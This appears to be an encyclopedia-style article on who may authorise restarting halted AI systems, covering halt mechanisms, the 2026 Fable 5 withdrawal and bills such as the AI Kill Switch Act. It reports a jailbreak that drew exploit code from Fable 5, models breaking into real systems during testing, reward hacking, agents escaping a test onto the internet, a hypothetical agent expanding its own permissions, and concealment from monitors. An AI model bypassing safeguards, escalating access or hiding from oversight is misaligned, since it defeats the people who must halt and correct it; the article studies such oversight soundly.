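# Who decides when halted AI systems may be restarted

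## What it means to halt and restart an AI system

Halting an AI system means stopping its use, running or training because somebody suspects a danger. A company may halt its own product, or a government may order it to. Restarting the system means resuming any of these activities, in full or in part. In the summer of 2026, for example, the developer Anthropic withdrew its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after a US government directive and restored them less than three weeks later.

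Public debate has mostly been about whether anyone can switch off a dangerous AI system and who may do it, with much less attention to restarting one. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found none that settles who may authorise a restart, or on what evidence.

Someone must eventually restart, replace or retire a halted system, and this may be someone other than whoever halted it. The halting authority is the person or body entitled to order a halt, and the restart authority is the one entitled to end it. Restart criteria are the conditions the system must meet before it returns, and the certifier judges whether it meets them. One office may hold all of these powers, or several may share them.

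### Models, systems and agents

An AI model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each small unit in the model acts on the next. During training, an algorithm sets these weights by running the model on a huge stock of examples and adjusting the weights when the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later stages refine the result, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Inference means running the trained model, which happens each time somebody asks it something. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

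Most people use AI through a system that combines one or more models with other parts, such as a chat window, a filter for harmful requests or a web connection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that plans towards a goal, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. An agent might create files or give work to other agents.

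Perez distinguishes the model inside an agent from the ordinary program that carries out its requests. The model only produces output, such as a request to send an email. The program holds the passwords and digital keys and does the sending. Taking away the program's keys therefore stops the email from being sent, whatever the model produces.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) explains that a model's weights change during training and usually stay fixed once the model is in use. A model that is switched off for a month therefore restarts with the same weights. The halt helps only if people use that time to learn something or change something.

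### What can be halted

A halt can be partial or complete. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to stop inference, terminate access, suspend one identified pattern of use, or shut a system down altogether.

Blocking user access is the mildest of these. The provider blocks an account, a region or the whole public, but can keep running the model for its own staff. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a commercial tool from the software firm MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account. A halt can also remove one capability and leave the rest, for instance by filtering out requests about hacking or cutting an agent off from one of its tools.

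Stopping inference goes further, because the model then computes nothing for anyone. But Perez points out that the agent's program may still be carrying out instructions the model issued a moment earlier.

Halting a training run is different in kind, because the worry is what the model is becoming. Perez reports that Anthropic rolled back the training of Mythos Preview in February 2026 after finding reward hacking, in which a model learns to collect its reward without doing the task as intended. The public did not learn of the rollback until August.

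An AI system can also be halted by shutting off the computers it runs on. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that doing this locally is technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." But *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power to a runaway system quickly. It also notes that on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when the grid connection failed. According to *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a halt at this level can shut down one chip or a whole data centre, and broader halts do more collateral damage.

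The level of the halt largely determines what a restart involves. One company can reopen an account in a minute. Resuming a training run means deciding to continue building a system whose abilities nobody has measured yet. When several firms control the switches, more than one may have to act before anything runs again.

None of these halts undoes actions the system has already taken, such as sending messages or making payments, so the work before a restart may include repairing their effects. Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, because copies remain on other people's machines.

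People do most of the halting. Perez examined 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found that the system was stopped in only 241. Built-in technical switches stopped 32 of those, and in the other 209 a company withdrew the system, an agency or court ordered a stop, or a provider cut off service. The underlying database collects reported harms, so it probably misses many quiet and successful stops, but the pattern suggests that there is usually an identifiable person or organization that halted the system and can be asked about restarting it.

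### Why restarting is a separate decision

People usually have to stop a system quickly and with little evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has introduced monitoring that alerts its safety teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pauses the model automatically if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. The model can therefore be paused before anyone has shown that it did anything wrong.

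Aviation works in a similar way. In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before investigators had determined the cause. It lifted the order twenty months later, after a software change, new pilot training and a regulatory review.

A low bar for halting an AI system makes sense because a restart can reverse a mistaken halt. The restart authority has less excuse to rush, since the system is off, the danger is mostly contained, and there is time to investigate. If the restart is a mistake, the system may harm people before it is halted again.

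*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes procedures for a single joint effort to build human-level AI that would make training easier to halt than to resume. Any worried staff member could trigger a first halt, and longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval. Before training resumed, the technical team would have to give the board a safety case, which is an argument backed by evidence that continuing would not pose intolerable risks.

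However, keeping a system halted does more harm each day. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt day-to-day work around the world and urges organisations to plan for one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may do needless harm if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait for proof. A halt temporarily eases this dilemma by giving policymakers time to gather evidence, but users must go without the system in the meantime.

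Kim, in *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety*, uses the term "reactivation resistance" for the human ability to keep a system off when pressure to restart it mounts. An organisation might be good at halting a system but bad at keeping it off. But a halt that can never be reversed can make the next one less likely. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for continuous checks on AI systems, points out that operators who expect every suspension to be permanent have reason to hide faults rather than correct them.

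### What may come back

A restarted system may differ from the one that was halted. Restarting the same system unchanged is reasonable if the alarm was false or the cause lay outside the system, but an outside cause is often only part of the explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models under test gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. Correcting the configuration closes that route but does not change whatever in the weights led the models to break in once they were online.

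A patched system has been repaired by changing either the model or the controls around it. Adding a filter or tightening permissions leaves the model's weights unchanged. Further training changes the weights, so earlier test results strictly apply only to the previous version of the model.

Developers can also go back to an earlier version, which at least has a track record. But that version may have the same fault without anyone having noticed, and developers can go back to it only if the surrounding software still works with it. For that reason, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes a requirement that deployment never create dependencies that prevent a safe rollback.

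A successor is a new model with new weights, perhaps under the old name. Releasing one is strictly a replacement, not a restart, but this distinction is easy to abuse because a rule that names only the halted model would allow the release of a near-copy. Extending the rule to all successors would make it resemble a licensing system for new models.

### Five questions for a restart rule

Any rule for restarting a halted AI system must specify who certifies the system, who authorises the restart, what evidence they need, what happens if nobody acts, and how much of the system returns at once. A hypothetical case shows how much each answer matters.

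A hospital uses an AI agent to book operating theatres. It is allowed only to edit the theatre calendar and read the staff rota. At 2 a.m., an alert shows that the agent has changed its own permissions and can now edit the rota too. The IT manager on duty cannot tell why. The agent may have hit an access error while moving an urgent case and bypassed it with an account tool that someone had left open. Or the model may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. She revokes the agent's credentials within minutes. By breakfast, clerks are booking theatres by telephone, and by Friday the hospital has postponed forty operations.

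The vendor, the hospital's security staff or an outside auditor could certify that the fault is gone. The vendor knows the agent best, but it loses money while the agent is off. The security staff are more detached, but they cannot see inside the model, and Perez observes that organisations that deploy AI generally depend on the provider's account of it. An outside auditor would be more independent and probably slower.

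The certifier reports whether the criteria are met. Authorising the restart is a different job, in which the restart authority decides whether the remaining risk is worth taking, given the postponed operations. The medical director or a health regulator might make that decision. The IT manager could halt the agent because she was on duty at two in the morning, but being on duty does not by itself qualify her to authorise the restart.

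The criteria might require the vendor to explain how the permissions changed, close that route, and replay the night's requests on a copy with no connection to the real calendar. A week without alerts would prove little, because monitoring can miss attacks. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks over ten trials, it never caught 20 of them and caught only 8 every time. The agent's logs are also suspect if its new permissions let it edit them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* covers a similar situation, in which assessors who have relied on contaminated tools or data must discard their conclusions and start again from independent criteria. The hospital would also want proof that revoking the credentials still stops the agent.

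Suppose the vendor files its report and nobody at the hospital replies. The agent stays off if the halt has no end date, but if the halt is subject to lapse, meaning that it ends automatically at a set time unless someone renews it, the agent comes back on, possibly with the fault still in it. For emergency orders by government, Perez favours a short expiry, with renewal only on a fresh showing of necessity, and wants each order to state the conditions for restarting and who may certify that they have been met. Hardware could instead make shutdown the default, as Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall: data-centre chips could stop working unless a message from the authorities arrived every minute.

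The agent can return in stages, each starting only after the previous one has gone well. *ARC-2* sets out such a process. At the hospital, the agent would first propose bookings that a clerk confirms before they take effect. It would then work under full human supervision in a trial limited to a fixed period and a fixed set of tasks, perhaps one ward's minor operations. It would return to normal running only after a formal audit of the cause and the repair. If the hospital had revoked its authorisation, the agent would need to be certified again.

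Disagreements about restarts are mostly about who should authorise them and what the default should be. Some would leave the decision to the developer, because it understands the system best. Others would have the agency that ordered the halt lift it, so that a company cannot release itself from a public order. A more cautious proposal is to require more approvals for a restart than for a stop. There is also a case for asking the consent of the people the system would put at risk, such as the patients and staff in the hospital. Some would have every halt expire on a set date unless the authority that ordered it justifies it again.

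## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 in response to an order from the US Commerce Department. This was the first time a government intervention had ended general access to an AI model, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Much of the public record consists of leaked letters, remarks by unnamed officials and Anthropic's own blog posts, so parts of this account rely on one side's claims.

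### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, used classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 redirected certain questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

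Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval before the launch.

Two days after the launch, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, called administration officials about a report by its researchers. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

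Accounts of the next day, Friday 12 June, differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without further details. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). These accounts may all be true, in which case Anthropic turned down a chance to halt its own product, though it is unclear how much officials had shown the company by then.

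Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's written order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick's order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, but not Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Checking people as they logged in would not have been enough. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that businesses had built the models into internal tools and agents, which pass on requests from staff of any nationality.

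The government ordered a halt only to foreign access, and Anthropic halted the rest in order to comply. If the company had been able to build a nationality check, it could in principle have restored Fable 5 for Americans alone without anyone's permission.

### Objections and negotiations

Anthropic complied with the government's directive but objected to it the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found minor vulnerabilities that were already public, and that other available models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that if everyone had to recall products on such grounds, this would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to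 block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

Outside experts mostly took the company's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the government would not have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

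Anthropic and the officials were partly judging different things. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by the output it produced, which was minor. Officials seem to have worried about the capabilities behind the safeguards. Anthropic hardly disagreed with them about those capabilities, since it describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. A jailbreak that produces minor output can be weak evidence of danger and still be a reason to inspect the safeguards.

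Technical staff from Anthropic met officials almost daily. According to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, co-founder Tom Brown dealt with Lutnick while chief executive Dario Amodei kept out of the way, which reduced friction. There was already friction because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after a dispute over military uses of its models, and the company was fighting that decision in court. US officials told Anthropic that the restrictions would end once it had met their security concerns, but nobody has published a list of what that involved.

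### A return in stages

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. An annex to the letter named the partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that they were more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could also use the model, but Fable 5 remained unavailable.

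Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, first on its own platforms and later through cloud providers. Accounts that date the return to 18 June are wrong. That day, four members of Congress sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026, office of Rep. Liccardo), about the model's "continued unavailability". Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* still described it as offline after 15 days. The error may come from the length of the suspension, which Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* gives as 18 days.

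Perez describes the restoration as sequenced and conditioned on evidence. It was clearly sequenced, but the stages differed in who could use the models, not in what the models could do. Mythos 5, the less guarded model, came back first. It is meant for the kind of security work that Fable 5's classifiers block, so a better classifier can hardly explain its return, and the choice of recipients probably does.

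The first stage also seems unlikely to have served as a trial for the second. The two letters came only four days apart, and Anthropic spent part of that time setting up access for the approved organisations. Neither the company nor the department has reported checking how the first stage went before opening the next. The formal end of the controls did not settle when the remaining Glasswing partners, American and foreign, would get Mythos 5. Anthropic was still coordinating this with the government on 30 June.

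### The order and its legal basis

The government published none of the letters. The 12 June order was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it now needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that such letters are normally private. Bloomberg obtained this one and published it on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, so the public knows its text and legal basis only through a leak.

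Lutnick cited two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. He did not explain why these models posed that risk.

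Lawyers doubted that either provision reached that far. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three department opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as not being an export. The military-intelligence rule also applies to particular countries, while the order covered every foreign national. Harvard Law Review adds that Fable 5 users never see its weights or code, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has released the technology to them. Mayer Brown concedes, however, that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

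The legal form also shaped the restart, because under an export-control order Anthropic could either apply for licences or wait for Lutnick to lift the requirement in another letter. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes him as imposing it "until further notice". The halt would therefore have continued indefinitely unless the department acted or a court struck the requirement down.

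Lutnick set no public conditions for lifting the requirement. A letter of 18 June from Rep. Liccardo's office, signed by members of both parties, asked what criteria the department would use to rescind the requirement or restore public access, how long this would take, and who in the administration would decide. The signers requested answers by 26 June, which turned out to be the day of the partial return. The passages that reporters have quoted from Lutnick's two later letters mention progress, safeguards and steps taken, but give no standard for judging them.

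### Who judged the repair and who allowed the return

Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed both the order that began the halt and the letters that ended it. The closest thing to a certifier was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so its researchers answered to Lutnick while helping to resolve his order.

Other agencies had a say in practice. On 27 June, Axios reported that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had not yet approved Fable 5's return, though other agencies already thought it safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also helped calm the dispute. By contrast, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee in July that the original order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. S&P Global (2026) reports that he distinguished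 these letters from ordinary export licences, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. More officials apparently had to agree to the return than to the withdrawal, although no published rule required this.

### The evidence for the return

Nearly all the technical evidence comes from Anthropic. The company trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may reveal some information, but not enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only one known technique, and Anthropic did not say how many attempts it is based on or how much its testers varied the technique.

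CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". That supports the return but makes the halt harder to understand, because the same department had stopped the model over the old safeguards less than three weeks earlier. The description of the test comes from Anthropic and gives no details of the method or the scores. When the controls ended, Axios still found it unclear what changes had satisfied the department.

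Anthropic also tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report to measure how much danger there had been. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Opus 4.8, which now receives the requests that the new classifier blocks, passed both tests. By Anthropic's own account, the fix blocked very little that users could not get from other models, so it may have done more to end the dispute than to reduce the risk.

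Anthropic warned that the new classifier would also block more harmless requests during routine coding. Within days, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, some users were complaining of restricted coding tasks and blocked answers to basic biology questions. The company promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate work.

The classifier also does not address the risk Lutnick had cited, that foreign military intelligence would get hold of the models. It blocks a prompting technique but does not restrict who can hold an account. Semafor reported that officials were worried about Mythos reaching partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. The list of approved institutions did address that worry for Mythos 5. Fable 5, however, went back to users around the world, and neither side announced a new check on who they were. Officials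 may have decided that users' identity no longer mattered once the safeguards were repaired, but they have not published that reasoning.

### What Anthropic promised in return

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Frenkel and Swanson report in *The New York Times* that the department also reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The return was therefore provisional, with no end date for the department's right to reconsider.

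Anthropic published a longer list of its own. The company would give government testers early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help. It would notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It also offered computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and promised to work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

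Most of this concerns models that did not yet exist. Only a small part bears on whether Fable 5 was safe to restart, and the rest reads more like the terms of a settlement. The halt gave the government leverage it had lacked ten days earlier, when President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a purely voluntary scheme for vetting frontier models. Kessler was fairly open about this at the July hearing. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he answered that companies now knew the government had "tools" at its disposal.

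One of Anthropic's proposals, a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, could help with future restarts. Anthropic began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first criterion. If both sides had accepted such a scale before June, they could have argued about a score, and a restart rule could have set the score at which a model may return. But the companies drafting the scale would also be subject to it.

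### Customers, lobbying and Congress

Customers had no warning of the withdrawal. Axios reported that developers found automated tasks stopped partway through and that companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Officials had justified the halt by the threat from China, but it sent some business to Chinese developers. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the order also cut off cyber defenders in allied countries. They waited longer than their American counterparts to get Mythos 5 back.

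One customer, the American company Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order vacated. According to its complaint, quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform". Commerce lifted the controls a week after the suit was filed.

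Anthropic had its own reason to hurry because it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, argues that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale. The government was also under some pressure because, as Rozenshtein observes, a long ban might have shaken confidence in the American AI industry.

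The company spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying between April and June, a company record and 26% more than in the previous quarter, according to Quartz (2026). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the company's lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, and that export controls were among their subjects. This is weak evidence that lobbying brought the models back, because the halt took up less than three weeks of the quarter and the total also covers cybersecurity, safety standards and other issues.

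Complaints in Congress were mostly about procedure. At the July hearing Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, objected to ad hoc enforcement and asked whether a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order. Kessler would not confirm the call and said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, criticised the use of private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. The Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

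### A case of misuse

The danger in June was that people would misuse Fable 5. Nobody suggested that the model was pursuing its own aims or working against Anthropic, which made the restart easier.

Testers could repeat Amazon's technique against the new classifier and count how often it worked. That is reasonable evidence about a filter, but it would be much poorer evidence about a misaligned model, which might behave well during testing and differently once it was back in use. The repair, as Anthropic describes it, also added to the controls around the model and left the model itself unchanged. A classifier that screens users' requests for signs of hacking offers little protection against a system that causes harm without being asked.

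The models stopped answering once Anthropic cut off access, and no one had to search for copies or for agents that were still running. Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak that had led to harm, so the two sides could negotiate for over two weeks without having to repair damage or consult victims.

Barring foreign employees from a halted model would be a worse problem if the model were misaligned. The order kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using Mythos 5 until 26 June and Fable 5 until 30 June, and Rozenshtein warned early on that such a bar could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the fault. Researchers could build a better filter without much access to Fable 5, but they would have to study a model to find out why it had turned against its developer.

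## What laws and bills say about ending a halt

The export-control provisions used for the June halt left Commerce Secretary Lutnick to decide how it should end. AI-specific laws would not have given him a procedure either. A few let an authority order a halt, and one American bill sets out such an order in detail, but almost none covers how a halt ends.

### A survey of forty instruments

Perez collected the national, regional and international instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, and the technical standards and voluntary company policies used alongside them. He left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that ban a particular output. For each of the remaining forty, he recorded whether it contains a binding stop provision, meaning one that lets a public authority order a halt, requires a private party to carry one out, or requires the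 ability to halt to be built in.

Only seven of the forty laws and bills have one: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Three of these (the EU act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law) provide a way to stop a system in operation. The others provide for suspending a service, revoking a licence or ordering a company to end a violation.

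The number is low partly because of how the laws and bills are counted. Thirteen of the forty are statutes on companion chatbots from twelve US states. They all address the same problem, and none contains a stop provision. If they counted as one, the tally would be seven out of 28.

Perez finds that nobody has settled who may authorise a restart, or on what evidence. He bases this on his reading of the provisions and did not record restart rules for each instrument. The provisions of the seven instruments, which he reprints, support this finding, although several imply a condition for restarting by naming what the company has to fix.

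The finding does not cover all of the law. One of the provisions he left out, in the Texas vehicle code, requires the state to suspend or restrict an automated vehicle that is not in safe operational condition. An official presumably has to be satisfied that the vehicle is safe before restoring its authorisation. Export-control law, the basis for the June halt, is also not among the forty.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

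Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power to slow or shut down AI systems that can cause catastrophic harm. Perez calls the bill the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

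The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. It covers a company if the company offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A literal reading would exempt a model in its first year, such as Fable 5 in June, but the drafters may have meant revenue from all such systems together. The Secretary of Homeland Security could change both definitions by rule.

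**The trigger.** The Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
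- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the bill's clause on deaths and damage requires any harm, although Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the department could act when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm. The department could also act if a model hid a single action from a monitor, so some halts would probably turn out to be false alarms. Perez objects, by contrast, that the Secretary could act only after a completed incident, not on imminent harm. His objection is weaker for concealment, which may well come before any damage.

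None of the four counts if it happens during red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) or other structured testing. In July 2026, according to Perez, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal test escaped onto the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that this was testing, but the department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The bill would probably not have applied to Fable 5, because the danger there was misuse.

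The bill lets the Secretary order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, from suspending one account to shutting the system down. The Secretary applies this test when issuing the order, and the bill does not require anyone to apply it again. A company might still argue later that a shutdown is no longer proportionate because the danger has passed.

The company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic records of how it ran), notify users, and confirm that it has carried out the order. Preservation is probably the most useful part of the bill for a later restart, because investigators can study the model as it was during the incident and the company can bring it back unchanged if the alarm was false. The bill does not specify how long the company must keep this material or who may examine it.

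The Secretary must then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review. The reviewers have to check only that the company has obeyed the order, not whether it has repaired the system. The Secretary must report to Congress on the order, but need not report again when it ends.

When writing rules on shutdown capability under the bill, the Secretary must consider a graduated set of measures: throttling a system, disabling one capability, suspending the system, shutting it down, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. The bill describes these measures only as ways to restrict a system, but an authority could take similar steps in reverse to bring one back in stages.

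**Reconsideration and review.** The company has 48 hours from the order to petition the Secretary for reconsideration, and the halt continues in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to decide, and a petition left unanswered by then is treated as refused. This rule prevents a dangerous system from restarting merely because an official missed a deadline, but it also lets the Secretary refuse without giving a reason.

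A company may be able to show within forty-eight hours that an order was a mistake, but that is rarely enough time to find out why a model misbehaved, let alone to retrain and test it. The company can petition to contest the halt, but it has no equivalent petition to file if it accepts the halt and repairs the system.

The company also has 60 days from the date of the order to ask the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit to review it. Courts ordinarily review an agency's decision using the evidence the agency had at the time, so evidence of a later repair would be hard to use there too.

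The Secretary could impose penalties of up to $20 million a day on a company that breached the emergency provisions, and up to $2 million a day for other breaches. The Secretary would first have to give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and consider factors such as gravity, culpability and good faith.

An order under the bill has no expiry date. The bill also doesn't require the Secretary to review the order or set criteria for a restart. Perez notes both omissions and proposes that such orders expire unless renewed. The Secretary could presumably withdraw an order, as agencies generally can, but the company would have no right to a decision on whether its repair was good enough. It might restart anyway and argue that it had already complied by shutting down once, but few companies would want to test that argument in court with $20 million a day at stake.

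### A halt on 1 March

Suppose the Secretary orders a company to shut down a model at noon on Monday 1 March 2027, and the company uses all the time the bill allows.

| Day | Date | Step under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | The Secretary issues the order. The company shuts the model down as soon as practicable and preserves its weights and telemetry. |
| 2 | 3 March | The 48 hours for petitioning the Secretary end at noon. The model stays off. |
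| 7 | 8 March | The Secretary's decision is due. Silence means refusal. |
| 30 | 31 March | No step is due. |
| 60 | 30 April | The time for petitioning the D.C. Circuit ends. |
| 61 onwards | From 1 May | The company has no further step to take, and the order has no end date. |

Engineers find the fault on 20 March and finish testing a repair on 14 April, six weeks after the deadline for petitioning the Secretary. The company can still go to court for another 16 days, but only to challenge the order of 1 March. If the repair takes until May, the company can write to the Secretary and wait, much as Anthropic had to negotiate in June. It might be able to sue over a refusal under general administrative law, but that would take time, and the bill does not provide for it.

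If the company ignores the order and keeps the model running for 30 days, and could have complied on the first day, the maximum penalty is 30 × $20 million, or $600 million. That is more than the $500 million in annual revenue that brings a company under the bill. The penalty would deter a very large developer less. A model that earns more than $7.3 billion a year brings in over $20 million a day, so even the maximum penalty would be less than the revenue from keeping it running. The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to enforce the order.

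### Laws already in force

The EU AI Act comes closer to setting restart criteria, though only by implication. Under Article 79, if a system breaches the act and presents a risk, a national market surveillance authority must require the company to bring it into compliance, withdraw it or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company does not do enough, the authority must itself restrict or remove the system.

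The act implies that a withdrawn or banned system may return once it complies. A company that withdrew its own system and corrected the breach could apparently decide for itself to put it back. If the authority imposed the ban, the authority would presumably have to lift it. The power to restart a system would then depend on who had acted first.

If EU-level review finds that a national measure halting a non-compliant system is justified, every other member state must restrict that system too. There is no equally clear way for the system to return to all of those countries once it has been repaired.

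Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the act but are still dangerous. The authority must require the company to ensure that the system "no longer presents that risk". This is the closest any of the seven instruments comes to a restart criterion, and it has the advantage of addressing the danger rather than the paperwork. But the article does not specify how the company should show that the risk is gone or who should certify it.

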